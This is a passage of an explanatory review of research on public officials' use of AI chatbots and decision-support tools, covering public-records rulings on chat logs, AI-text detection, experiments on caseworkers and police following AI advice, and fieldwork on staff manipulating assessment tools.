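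The public's right to see the chats depends on the state. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* concludes that in North Carolina both prompts and answers are subject to the public records law if an official uses the chatbot to carry out her duties. Because that test depends on the work rather than the device, it would seem to cover chats on a private phone too. In California, *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026), published by CSDA, an association of local agencies, still treated whether agencies must keep prompts and disclose answers as an open question.

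Kentucky's attorney general reached nearly the opposite conclusion from North Carolina's School of Government. In *25-ORD-365* (2025), the attorney general agreed with the city of Louisville that it could withhold ChatGPT histories from the mayor's office as notes and preliminary drafts. The attorney general reasoned that prompts resemble an employee's notes, and that a chatbot's answers can never be more than drafts because city policy requires a person to review everything it produces.

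The attorney general based the decision on the city's written policy, not on evidence that anyone followed it. An employee could copy a chatbot's answer into a letter without reading it, and the city could still withhold the chat because its policy says someone reviews such text. The public would see the letter but could not compare it with the chatbot's version. A rule on human oversight can therefore make it harder to find out whether oversight takes place. The attorney general added that a chatbot's answer could count as a final document in other circumstances, so a city without such a policy might get a different decision.

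Rules on keeping records can have a similar effect. In a January presentation, the Georgia AI Advisory Council (2026) listed "transitory by default" and "manual record declaration" among the trends in how governments treat AI logs. If employees have to declare which of their chats are worth keeping, an official who breaks a rule in a chat will usually decide whether the evidence is kept.

These gaps mostly hide forbidden use, so logs probably understate it. Journalists' choice of examples makes it look more common, because a tilted contract is more newsworthy than routine email editing. Heavy users can also distort counts of threads. Spell's history alone is about three-fifths the size of the whole *GovChat* collection, so a few such users could determine what a jurisdiction's staff appear to do with AI. Researchers who want to describe typical officials should count people as well as threads.

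### Detecting AI text without the logs

If the chats are missing, researchers can look for signs of AI use in the documents themselves. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, did this with 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources. They used Pangram, a commercial detector trained on pairs of human-written and AI-written texts. Pangram splits a document into short passages, classifies each one and reports the share classified as AI-generated.

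Atkinson and O'Bryan compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with documents from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The detector flagged almost nothing in the 2021 documents, where almost any flag must be a false alarm. By 2026, the flagged share had risen by a statistically significant amount in four of the ten sources. It averaged 5 percent for the American sources (margin 1 to 11 percent) and 7 percent for the Chinese ones (2 to 12 percent). It reached 10 percent for *Military Review*, a US Army journal, and 13 percent for China's internet regulator. An average of 10 percent could mean that ChatGPT wrote one article in ten or that every author used it for a few paragraphs.

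The Pangram detector found no sign of AI writing in documents from the White House science office, but the sample contained only five of them from 2026. The detector's maker also helped fund the study, although Atkinson and O'Bryan cite independent evaluations that rate Pangram as the best commercial detector.

Detectors are more useful for following trends than for accusing individuals. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 letters, of which 500 are AI-written, and its detector catches 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the human-written letters. It will flag 450 AI-written letters and 95 human-written ones, so about one accusation in six would be false. Paraphrasing can also fool a detector, and accuracy may fall on unfamiliar kinds of text. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend that anyone publishing such results report overall trends and look for other evidence before making claims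 about single documents.

An auditor could use the method to test compliance with a labelling rule. If the share of text flagged as AI-written rose sharply in a city's policy papers but no labels appeared, staff would probably be ignoring the rule. But Everett's newer policy recommends disclosure only for "more than mere language refinement", and detectors can't yet reliably distinguish text that AI drafted from text it polished. Detectors also can't show whether anyone checked the text or which tool produced it.

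All ten sources in the pilot are national bodies or publications whose documents anyone can download. Marta's refusal letters are confidential, so only the county or an auditor with access could run the test. The letters are likely to contain standard paragraphs that many caseworkers share, which would make it hard to tell who had used AI. If the county uploaded the letters to a commercial detector without removing Mr Hale's details, it might also break its own rule on protected data.

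## Experiments on rule-breaking and on checking AI advice

In an experiment, researchers divide people into groups at random and change one thing for one of the groups. If the groups then behave differently, and they are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, the change is probably the cause. Causes are harder to find from chat logs, which can show that an official sent out a chatbot's text unchanged but not what would have made her act differently. Comparing officials who use forbidden chatbots with colleagues who don't is also little help, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as age, workload or boldness.

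Most experiments on officials and AI use vignettes, which are short invented cases. Participants read that a robber has fled or that a client has received a cash gift, and they choose what to do. The researchers can decide whether the AI's advice is right, whereas in real casework it is often impossible to know. But a participant's bad choice has no real consequences, such as a robber escaping or a client losing benefits.

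### Competition as a reason to break an AI rule

Officials may be more willing to use a forbidden chatbot if private competitors have one. Frisch-Aviram, Spanghero Lotta and Jordão de Carvalho (2024), in *Chat-Up*, used focus groups with 14 people and a survey experiment with 279 to study whether frontline officials would use chatbots like ChatGPT even if their organisation did not allow it. The officials intended to break the rule when their private-sector competitors had access to AI tools.

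Theories of rule-breaking mostly concern workload, clients, colleagues and the risk of getting caught, but several could account for this result. Suppose a public job counsellor learns that private recruitment agencies write CVs with AI. She may fear that her clients will lose out, which would make her use of a chatbot prosocial rule-breaking. She may worry that her office will lose its funding to the agencies. Or she may resent a ban that doesn't apply to others doing the same job. An approved chatbot would deal with all three concerns, so a manager might not need to know which one matters most.

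The finding is most relevant where public and private services overlap, as in job placement, teaching and health care. Most police officers have no private competitor, and neither does Marta, because no private company decides who gets help with rent in her county.

The study was exploratory, and its sample of 279 people was small for an experiment. If researchers split that many people evenly between two versions of a case, and about half of each group said they would use the chatbot, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 12 percentage points. An experiment of this size can detect a strong effect but could easily miss a moderate one, and it can estimate the size of an effect only roughly.

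The article also first appeared in April 2024, when a private competitor with AI was still fairly new. According to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini now dominate AI use in the public sector, largely because individuals have adopted them on their own. Officials today probably assume that their competitors have AI, whether or not a vignette mentions it. A repeat of the experiment could therefore find a smaller difference between the groups even if competition still pushes officials to break the rules.

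### From intention to conduct

Frisch-Aviram and colleagues measured what officials intended to do. Some who say they would use a forbidden chatbot never will. Saying yes in a survey carries no risk, but at work they may remember a colleague who got a warning or find that the IT department has blocked the website. Others will say they wouldn't use one and then do so when they still have twenty letters to write at five o'clock. Some officials, like Marta with her unsigned letter, will not even see what they do as a breach.

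Random assignment deals with part of this problem, because if officials in both groups overstate their obedience equally, the difference between the groups can still be about right. But a vignette about competitors may also give officials who would use the chatbot anyway a respectable excuse to admit it, since they have just read that private firms use one. Some of the measured effect could then come from greater willingness to admit use, without any change in what officials would do.

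To study officials' conduct, an agency could tell a random half of its offices how private firms use AI, then count each office's visits to chatbot websites on the agency's network. The count would be better evidence than officials' stated intentions, but it would miss visits on personal phones, which staff in the informed offices might have more reason to switch to.

### Whether people defer to machines more than to experts

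Automation bias and selective adherence would both defeat the purpose of human oversight. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits what one already believes and ignoring it otherwise. An official who does this still rejects some advice, so her record of overrides may look like careful oversight.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, published online in 2022 and in print in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow a prediction more often when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human expert. Participants in the Netherlands saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Those told it came from an algorithm did not follow it more often, either in the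 first study, with 605 participants, or in the second, with 904.

The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The effect was about the same for the algorithm and the human expert. An agency that replaced a prejudiced adviser with a neutral algorithm could therefore still get prejudiced decisions, because people would follow its advice selectively.

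These participants were not civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time the selective pattern did not appear. They ran this third study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but the civil servants may also have recognised what the study was about and avoided the answer that looked bad. In either case, the experiment is weak evidence that officials follow AI advice selectively along ethnic lines.

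The results on automation bias are also narrower than they seem. They show that people did not follow an algorithm more than they followed an expert, which could be true even if both groups followed bad advice far too often. To predict whether its caseworkers will catch wrong scores, a benefits office needs to know how often they accept them, regardless of how they would treat a colleague's opinion.

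### Advice that matches professional judgement

Police officers seem to trust an AI tool more when it agrees with them. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports a survey from May and June 2021 that gave Dutch officers up to three invented cases: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. An imaginary AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted how the offenders would flee. It recommended one of two places where the officer could help close off the area, and officers chose between the two. Local departments sent the survey to about 400 officers, and 124 completed at least one case, for a total of 294 responses.

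The researchers had first interviewed officers to learn which place experience would favour. Officers said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always escape in fast cars by the motorway. A recommendation to wait near the motorway therefore matched professional judgement, and one to go to the other place contradicted it. The researchers randomly assigned which recommendation each officer saw and whether it came with a short explanation.

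Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Advice that matched their professional judgement scored about 0.4 points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.25 points. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, because they trust and follow AI recommendations that confirm what they already think.

The evidence is reasonably good on officers' trust in the advice but much weaker on what they did. Officers did not dismiss even the advice that contradicted professional judgement, which had an average trust score between 4.7 and 5.0, well above the middle of the scale. The main analysis did not compare how often officers followed each kind of advice. Instead, it found that each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 percent higher odds of following the advice, with an uncertainty range from almost zero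 to about 62 percent.

Together, the two results imply a small effect. If agreement with professional judgement affected choices only through trust, it would raise an officer's chance of following the advice from 50 to about 52 percent. Agreement could also affect choices directly, since an officer who already wants to wait by the motorway will go there whatever she thinks of the system, but then the AI has not changed her decision. The researchers included a group that received no recommendation, which could have shown how much the advice changed choices, but they left it out of the analysis because it did not fit their hypotheses.

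Neither place was the correct answer, so an officer who rejected a recommendation to leave the motorway unguarded may have corrected the machine's mistake or made one of her own. Selten and colleagues recognise that officers who trust their experience can correct faulty advice, but will probably miss errors that agree with their prejudices and may resist a fair system that could correct those prejudices.

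### Explanations and trust

Designers often hope that officials will judge advice better if the system explains it, and the AI Act's design rules rest partly on a similar hope. In the Dutch experiment, the explanation for the cash machine case was that robbers often flee by the motorway. Such explanations raised trust by about 0.13 points, which was too little to distinguish from chance. A larger study might confirm a small effect, but explanations would still matter less than whether the officer already agreed with the advice.

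In a later experiment, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired police officers and members of the public. The combined explanations made the retired officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions. None of the formats produced appropriate trust, which roughly means relying on advice when it is good and doubting it when it is bad.

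More trust without better judgement could make oversight worse, because officials would accept bad advice with more confidence. These results come from two policing tasks, though, and explanations may work better when officials can check them. For example, a caseworker can open the paragraph of a regulation that a chatbot cites and compare it with the answer, but an officer who is told that "robbers often flee by the motorway" has nothing to look up.

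### Caseworkers with good and bad chatbots

The most informative experiment on chatbots and casework tested the effects of both correct and incorrect advice. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The caseworkers help people apply for food assistance and other programmes but cannot approve or refuse claims, so they are not frontline officials in the strict sense, though they work with the same rules and many of the same clients as those officials.

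Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. Experts who had audited such cases for two American states checked the answers. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard by basing the topics on mistakes that government eligibility workers make.

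A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers had prepared these suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong. Depending on the caseworker, between 53 and 100 percent of the suggestions were correct.

| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Number of caseworkers | Average share of questions they answered correctly |
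|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49 percent |
| 53–73 percent | 26 | 57 percent |
| 80–93 percent | 17 | 73 percent |
| 96–100 percent | 51 | 76 percent |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average, and a good one helped a great deal. But the benefit levelled off as the chatbot became more accurate, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot would have scored at least 96 percent by copying every suggestion, yet they did only slightly better than those whose chatbot was wrong on several questions. On hard questions, a perfect chatbot raised accuracy from 22 to 65 percent, so caseworkers still got about a third of them wrong even though the chatbot showed them the right answer.

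Wrong suggestions made caseworkers considerably less accurate. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion to show, caseworkers without a chatbot answered 38 percent correctly. A correct suggestion raised this to 73 percent, and a wrong one lowered it to about 18 percent. The harm was greatest on easy questions, which caseworkers on their own answered correctly at least 75 percent of the time. Wrong suggestions cut their accuracy on these by about two-thirds.

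Marta could therefore know the correct appeal deadline and still accept a wrong one from a confidently worded draft. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestion available for each question, so ordinary chatbot errors may be easier to spot.

The same figures suggest that a chatbot needs to be much more accurate for some tasks than for others. On easy questions, a correct suggestion could raise caseworkers' accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by about 50, so a chatbot would have to be right more than about four times in five to do more good than harm. Across all 35 questions, it would have to be right only a little more than a third of the time, because caseworkers knew so few of the answers themselves.

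Caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy. They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and their level of agreement did not differ significantly with chatbot quality. They also spent about the same time on each question with a chatbot as without, 37 against 38 seconds. Reading the suggestion and then working out the answer independently would probably have taken longer.

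### What human review added and removed

These results are a problem for rules that rely on a human check to catch errors. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions like those 35 and gets 90 right. If caseworkers respond as they did in the experiment, they will keep about 66 of the 90 correct answers and correct about 2 of the 10 wrong ones. They will end up with about 68 correct answers, compared with 38 if they worked alone and 90 if they accepted all of the chatbot's answers.

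This sum is only an illustration, because it combines caseworkers who saw chatbots of different quality. It also doesn't show that an agency should remove the caseworker, because multiple-choice questions supply all the relevant facts. In an interview, somebody has to find out that a client is disabled before anyone can apply the rule about medical travel. Nava, which builds digital public services, had developed a chatbot for these caseworkers. It answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76 percent of a set of open-ended versions.

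Gosciak and colleagues regard unused good advice as a much larger problem than wrong advice, at least if chatbots keep improving. They are probably right about average accuracy, but an agency may have reasons to care more about the errors the chatbot introduces. A client who gets a wrong answer is worse off than before the chatbot arrived if the caseworker knew the right answer and abandoned it on the chatbot's advice, but not if the caseworker never knew the rule. A flawed chatbot can also give thousands of clients the same wrong answer, while caseworkers' own mistakes vary more.

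Telling officials to be more sceptical of the chatbot, or to trust it more, would not solve both problems. Sceptical caseworkers would reject more wrong suggestions but also more correct ones, unless they could tell them apart. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found little evidence that warnings work, and that warnings may reduce trust in accurate advice. They are now testing whether citations to the rules help.

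They also suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible. This is sensible for questions that caseworkers can reliably answer or look up. But correct suggestions helped most on hard questions, and some eligibility questions will be hard. If chatbots were banned for these, caseworkers would get many of them wrong.

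### Why police officers and caseworkers reacted differently

The Dutch officers appeared to trust their own judgement over the machine, while the Los Angeles caseworkers often changed right answers to wrong ones. Part of the difference may be that the caseworkers were less sure of their knowledge to begin with, which made them easier to sway. Every street-level officer has trained to deal with fleeing offenders, and many have done so on duty. Only 4 percent of the caseworkers said they were very familiar with the material in the questions, and they said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work.

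If confidence is the main factor, training could make officials better at rejecting wrong advice that contradicts what they know, but also less willing to accept correct advice that does. The most dangerous errors would be those that match what a confident official already believes. A caseworker who distrusts applicants from a certain neighbourhood is unlikely to question a fraud score that flags one of them, and an auditor will see two apparently independent judgements that agree.

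The tasks also differed, so confidence may not be the whole explanation. The police system recommended a place, while the chatbot gave several sentences of reasoning that appeared gradually, as if someone were typing. Fluent text may persuade people more than a point on a map. An experiment could test this by giving the same officials both kinds of advice, on questions they know well and on questions they don't.

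The nonprofit caseworkers may also have been unusually open to chatbots. Only 10 percent had negative views of them, and a third had taken part in a pilot of Nava's chatbot. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, by contrast, staff in professions such as social welfare and housing used AI less and were the most concerned about bias. Government caseworkers may therefore follow fewer wrong suggestions and ignore more good ones. They also tend to have more training in fewer programmes, which should help them catch errors.

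### What a short hypothetical task leaves out

The Los Angeles assessment took roughly half an hour, at about 38 seconds a question. The caseworkers had nobody waiting to see them and no other files to finish. Lipsky blamed such pressures for rubber-stamping, so participants may have checked more carefully in the experiments than they would in a busy office. Even so, 37 percent of the caseworkers failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, partly because distraction is normal in this job. The results were similar when they were excluded.

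In another respect the task was harder than real work, because the researchers asked caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help. In practice, checking a chatbot's answer usually means opening the regulation or asking a colleague. The experiment tested whether people can recognise a wrong answer from memory, which is a different and probably less reliable skill. Marta may easily catch a wrong deadline if she has five minutes and the regulation open.

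Participants also faced no consequences. Researchers call an official's sense that she will have to justify a decision "felt accountability." Felt accountability is more likely to make her check each file if her supervisor asks about a random sample of all her decisions, rather than only those in which she overrode the AI. Neither the police experiment nor the caseworker experiment varied whether participants expected to justify their decisions, so the results can't show how much more carefully officials would check if they expected to be asked.

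Researchers have started to vary the official's organisation in experiments. *Value alignment in the public sector*, a survey experiment registered to run from May to June 2026, randomly assigns participants to scenarios with different management styles, such as bureaucratic or participatory, and different descriptions of the values behind an AI system. Participants then say how they would decide invented cases. The results could show whether people respond differently to the same advice in different offices, though reading a sentence about a participatory manager is a weak substitute for having worked under one for years.

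Short tasks also can't show how officials' checking changes with experience. A caseworker whose chatbot has been right for six months may stop checking it, while one who has had to apologise to a client for its mistake may check everything for a while. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias mainly occurs in fields where systems have been very reliable for a long time, and frontline work had no such history when they wrote. As chatbots make fewer errors, the early Dutch studies, which found no automation bias, become a less reliable guide to what officials will do.

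Records from real agencies can show how often officials with full caseloads override a tool, but they rarely show which overrides were right. An agency could learn both by placing a few known errors, such as a wrong appeal deadline, in the letters its AI assistant drafts. It would count how many errors its caseworkers corrected and keep the uncorrected letters from going out.

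## Interviews and observation in the workplace

Researchers who interview staff and sit in on meetings can discover choices that caseworkers make at work but not in an experiment, such as how to describe a family on the form, whether to open the scoring tool at all and what to tell a supervisor afterwards. They can also discover choices that nobody would have thought to put in a survey.

Researchers need consent from the agency and then from each employee. An agency that expects to look bad can refuse, and an official who pastes case files into a forbidden chatbot has little reason to volunteer. The samples are also small. If one caseworker in ten used a tactic, a researcher who interviewed 13 of them at random would have a 25 percent chance of missing it. Interviews can establish that a tactic exists and why people use it, but they are poor evidence that it is rare.

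The studies of decision-support tools discussed here were published between 2020 and 2023, and their fieldwork was done earlier. The research on chatbots is from 2025 and 2026 but mostly covers office staff.

### Ignoring the score

*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court in the United States. Police and legal professionals resented predictive algorithms because they feared that the software would devalue their skills and help managers watch them. They resisted by using the software as little as possible (foot-dragging) and by making the data about their work less informative ("data obfuscation").

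Officials who fear surveillance have a reason to resist even an accurate tool. A patrol officer may accept that the software predicts burglaries well but still object if it also shows her sergeant where she spent her shift.

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services about three tools, one American and two British. Two of the four sites had not yet started using their tool in everyday work, so practitioners there could only say what they expected to do. Five of the 13 ignored the tool or expected to. One had visited a school to discuss a child whom the tool rated high risk, and learned that the child had died. Others rejected the software because they thought it could not use written observations, although the study's two AI tools both drew on case notes.

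Some of this behaviour is hard to call resistance. One practitioner said she would phone the school about a child whose attendance worried a colleague, even if the tool showed 100 percent. Checking the output against another source in this way is what a rule on human oversight requires.

### Combining the score with one's own judgement

Nine of Snow's 13 practitioners were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool but did not always follow it. (Two of the 13 fitted more than one group.) They used scores to decide which cases to look at first, to start conversations with families earlier or to double-check a decision they had made. One knew her tool's data were out of date. She used it only to pick out priority children, then gave partner organisations two weeks' notice to gather current information before they met.

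This seems to be the behaviour that oversight rules are meant to produce, but seven of the nine practitioners also showed signs of bias when Snow gave them invented cases. In one case, the tool rated a boy low risk apart from his poor school attendance. The practitioners also learned that a week earlier someone had wrongly closed an almost identical case, in which the child was being abused. Several said they would be more cautious as a result. Snow interprets this as a bias towards memorable events, partly because they described themselves as worried or oversensitive. Their caution could also be sensible, since a recent mistake in a near-identical case is evidence about similar cases, and Snow concedes that the interviews can't rule this out.

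Several practitioners were comfortable with the tool because its output usually matched their own judgment. This is a clearer warning sign because it is close to selective adherence.

Only one practitioner appeared to defer to the tool. She first said that even five risk flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a child with a high-risk rating whom she had met and had no concerns about, and the practitioner said that with five flags she would investigate immediately. Her account of her own practice changed within an hour, and her second answer may reflect caution more than trust in the software. Closing a case against her own judgement because the score was low would be stronger evidence of deference, but nobody in the study did this.

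This doesn't show that deference is rare among child protection workers. Even if the 13 had been a random sample, one case among them would be compatible with a true share of about a third. At least one agency had also told its staff not to rely solely on the tool, so any of them who admitted doing so would have been admitting that they ignored an instruction. People may also not notice when they defer. The Los Angeles caseworkers who abandoned correct answers on a chatbot's advice would probably have said they had used their own judgement.

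Practitioners who combined the score with their own judgement tended to understand the tool better than those who ignored it. More training may not remove this difference, since Snow found that colleagues who had received the same training on the same tool understood it very differently. Perhaps people who find a tool useful go on to learn how it works.

### Entering data to get the wanted result

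An official who can't change a tool's recommendation may still be able to change the information entered into the tool. Saxena and colleagues observed this at the child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, where they attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. Saxena and Guha described it again after observing 80 meetings in the same child-welfare system. The interviewees in the two papers have matching job titles and years of experience, so they are probably the same 20 people, and the second paper does not independently confirm the first. The interviewees work for a private non-profit under contract to the state, but they have to use the state's tools.

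One of these tools is Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), in which a caseworker scores a foster child on 104 items. The scores were originally meant to help professionals discuss the child's needs and plan care. The state now also uses them to set payments to foster parents, which are higher for children with greater needs. Caseworkers repeat the assessment every six months, so foster parents who help a child recover can then be paid less.

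When foster parents objected to the payment, caseworkers raised the scores until the tool produced a higher amount. Good foster homes are scarce, and a child who has to move again may find it harder to form lasting relationships. Caseworkers also considered the basic rate too low. But one supervisor said that foster parents who had received $1,500 for the previous child would demand the same for the next, whatever that child needed.

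Some false entries reflected a child's needs better than accurate ones would have. CANS covers only the past 30 days, but one child became seriously ill every year around the holidays, when a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. The team raised the scores in advance because the form had no place to record an expected need, a good example of prosocial rule-breaking. Staff used the same technique for a worse purpose when residential centres were full, changing scores so they could place children in homes that were poorly equipped to look after them.

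Half of the interviewees said that new caseworkers learned to handle CANS this way from their colleagues and through experience. Part of the skill was raising the payment without attracting attention. This fits the theory that officials learn what a rule means by watching one another. It also suggests that a training course on the correct use of CANS would have had limited effect, especially as staff already had to pass a certification in it.

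The practice did harm even when the motive was good. The scores stopped reflecting children's mental health, and some children were sent to services they did not need. Any new tool trained on these records would partly reflect how much foster parents wanted to be paid. The practice also leaves no record of an override. A caseworker can edit the scores until she gets the recommendation she wants and then accept it, so an auditor who compares recommendations with decisions will find perfect agreement.

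Only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, the staff who work most directly with families, because the researchers preferred experienced staff and most case managers leave within two years. Eight were supervisors, so much of the evidence is second-hand, though supervisors have little reason to invent a practice that reflects badly on their own teams.

### Criticising the tool openly

Officials also comply with tools they object to. The state required the same agency to use a checklist to screen foster children over ten for the risk of sex trafficking. Staff had to refer a child to a specialist team if they found one serious warning sign or three milder ones, such as unexplained clothes or money. Many appreciated that the checklist had made them more alert. But they objected to the automatic referral, saying it took children away from caseworkers they trusted and overloaded the specialists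 with cases that did not need them. If staff were right, following the rule strictly left the specialists less time for the children it was meant to protect.

Officials may be more willing to keep using a flawed tool if someone acts on their criticism of it. Two practitioners in Snow's study worked with the same tool and knew its data were out of date. One felt nobody had listened to her complaints, and she ignored the tool. The agency invited the other to help with a pilot to improve the data, and she kept using the tool. Two cases are too few to prove the point, but they are consistent with earlier experiments in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it slightly.

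Staff at the child-welfare agency mostly liked another of its tools, 7ei ("seven essential ingredients"), which the agency had developed itself to help teams discuss how trauma had affected a child. A team scores seven areas of the child's life together, tracks them over time and agrees on what to do. The agency's leaders refused to combine the scores into a single index because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate one. They also provided training, regular meetings and advice from experienced colleagues. Even so, 11 of the 20 interviewees said the tool added to an already heavy workload.

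7ei may have been popular because staff were free to interpret it, or because no payment depended on it, which gave them much less reason to falsify it. The comparison with CANS can't separate these two explanations.

Tools also depend on records that several officials may have written together. For the 2021 Danish study *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop with 35 caseworkers and interviewed five job-placement specialists in a public employment service. They describe documentation there as collaborative work. A designer who treats these records as neutral data will overlook colleagues' choices about what to write down.

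### Moving between official and commercial chatbots

With chatbots, officials can choose a different tool instead of working around the one they have. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), an interview study from the Joint Research Centre, covers eight administrations, including the cities of Copenhagen and Helsinki, Italy's social security institute and part of the European Commission. The researchers conducted 31 interviews, averaging 35 minutes each, between March and November 2025.

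Many interviewees had an official chatbot at work, and one called theirs "basically a ChatGPT clone". But staff often found that the official tools could do less than commercial ones, partly because employers had restricted them to protect data. They switched between the two depending on the task and convenience. Staff whose employers supplied no tool used personal accounts. One data scientist suspected that "grey area use" of commercial tools was "very significant", which is evidence of what insiders believe but doesn't measure how common such use is.

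If an agency buys an AI assistant and then disables its most useful features, staff may therefore keep a commercial one open in another window. The agency may have a good reason for disabling the features. A tool restricted to public information can't leak a case file, but it also can't help with a letter about that case.

Rules on commercial tools were often missing, fragmented or unclear, and staff set their own limits. They mainly used chatbots for low-risk tasks and were more careful with sensitive material. This practice is reassuring only if staff judge the risk correctly. The interviewees probably judged risk better than most officials, because the researchers sought people with experience of generative AI projects. The interviewees were nine project managers, eight senior managers, six IT specialists, five data scientists, two policy officers and a professor. None had the job title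 of caseworker, even at the Norwegian welfare administration, which was piloting generative AI to help caseworkers draft letters. The researchers also asked interviewees to suggest others, which tends to produce a sample of people who know one another.

### Limits that staff set for themselves

Staff at the Mexico City Congress also worked out their own limits, in an institution that appeared to have no formal rules on AI. *Governing Before Rules* (Bárcena Juárez and Cardona-Gómez, 2026) is based on an online survey of 42 legislative advisers, a three-hour workshop in November 2025 with about 50 people, including legislators, and background interviews with two experts. The advisers serve legislators and don't decide what members of the public get, so they are not frontline officials. But they share some of the same pressures. For example, 57 percent received urgent requests at least three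 or four times a week.

Half of the 42 respondents used AI in their work for the congress, mostly ChatGPT. This figure can't be applied to all of the roughly 180 advisers, because the researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and the workshop. None of the 21 users said they had learned to use AI for work through official training.

In the workshop, teams sorted possible uses of AI into acceptable, doubtful and unacceptable. They accepted summaries, comparisons of documents and rough drafts of speeches, but rejected fully automated bills and any legal assessment without human reasoning. One background interviewee said AI had helped staff check more than 400 articles of a law for inconsistencies during a recent reform. The same person warned that changing a single verb or noun could alter what legislators intended.

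Before the discussion began, the researchers had explained a three-way division similar to the one the teams agreed on, and they acknowledge that this probably influenced the result. They had also asked for general standards, so that nobody had to disclose their own behaviour. The exercise therefore shows what advisers consider right when they have three hours to discuss it, and they may act differently when they get an urgent request in the evening.

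The advisers' limits also dealt mainly with who writes and checks the final text, and less with where the documents go. Sixty percent of survey respondents chose false information as a major risk, while 38 percent chose leaks of confidential information. Yet an adviser who compares two confidential drafts in ChatGPT sends both to a private company, even if they check every word of the answer. Bárcena Juárez and Cardona-Gómez add that the accepted uses are safe only with approved tools and proper confidentiality.

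### AI notes of a home visit

Social workers face similar questions when they use AI note-taking tools, which turn a recorded conversation into a draft case note. The social worker has to check a draft about a conversation that only she and the family witnessed. She could look up an appeal deadline, but she can look up what the mother said only if the agency has kept the recording and she has time to listen to it.

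A recording also misses much of what matters on a visit. One of Snow's practitioners said she looked at whether the family had electricity and food in the fridge, whether the carpet was sticky and whether people made eye contact. A tool that works only from sound would leave out most of this, so its draft could be an accurate summary of the conversation and still a poor record of the visit. A tired social worker who checked the draft for errors might find none.

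She might also adapt to the tool by saying aloud what she sees, but few parents would react well to hearing a visitor describe their home. Adding her observations afterwards seems more practical, though it uses up some of the time the tool saved. An observer who had attended the visit could compare the final note with what happened, which no survey or chat log would allow.

### What managers do

Managers can tolerate a practice, avoid finding out about it or encourage it. The child-welfare supervisors tolerated the editing of CANS scores. Several were angry about it, but a supervisor who insisted on honest scores might have lost a foster home. One said that supervisors themselves felt pressure to raise the scores. The agency also judged caseworkers partly on whether they submitted the assessments on time, which rewarded them for finishing the form even if it was inaccurate.

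Managers can ignore chatbot use more easily because it leaves fewer traces. One of the experts interviewed in Mexico City described AI use as "a personal matter of each deputy, technician, or advisor". This arrangement appeals to managers because they get faster work without having to approve a tool or take responsibility for it. Some would also find it hard to object because they use chatbots themselves. In the Joint Research Centre's survey from early 2024, 30 percent of public managers said they used ChatGPT or similar tools at work.

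Other organisations have encouraged staff to experiment with AI where the employer can see the results. Copenhagen set up secure environments for municipal employees to test AI, and Helsinki trialled Microsoft Copilot with 860 employees. The Joint Research Centre chose administrations that were already adopting generative AI, so these examples are weak evidence of how a typical benefits office behaves.

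Managers who encourage AI use may still interfere with the results. Kuika Watat, Jonathan and Zhang (2025), in *Why Generative Artificial Intelligence Does Not Survive First Contact with Bureaucracy*, argue that in policymaking political leaders filter AI outputs to suit their strategy, while technical staff adjust conclusions under pressure. Similarly, a frontline supervisor might welcome a chatbot's advice when it supports refusing a claim but question it otherwise.

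### Innovation from below or loss of accountability

Some see shadow AI as useful innovation by people who know the work. The European interviewees said chatbots saved them time on briefs, notes and emails, and helped them test ideas. The Mexico City advisers found uses for AI, and reasons to limit it, before their institution did. An agency deciding which tasks an approved assistant should cover could learn a lot from staff who have already tried AI in their work. However, people who like a tool may overestimate how much it helps them, and neither study measured the quality of the work.

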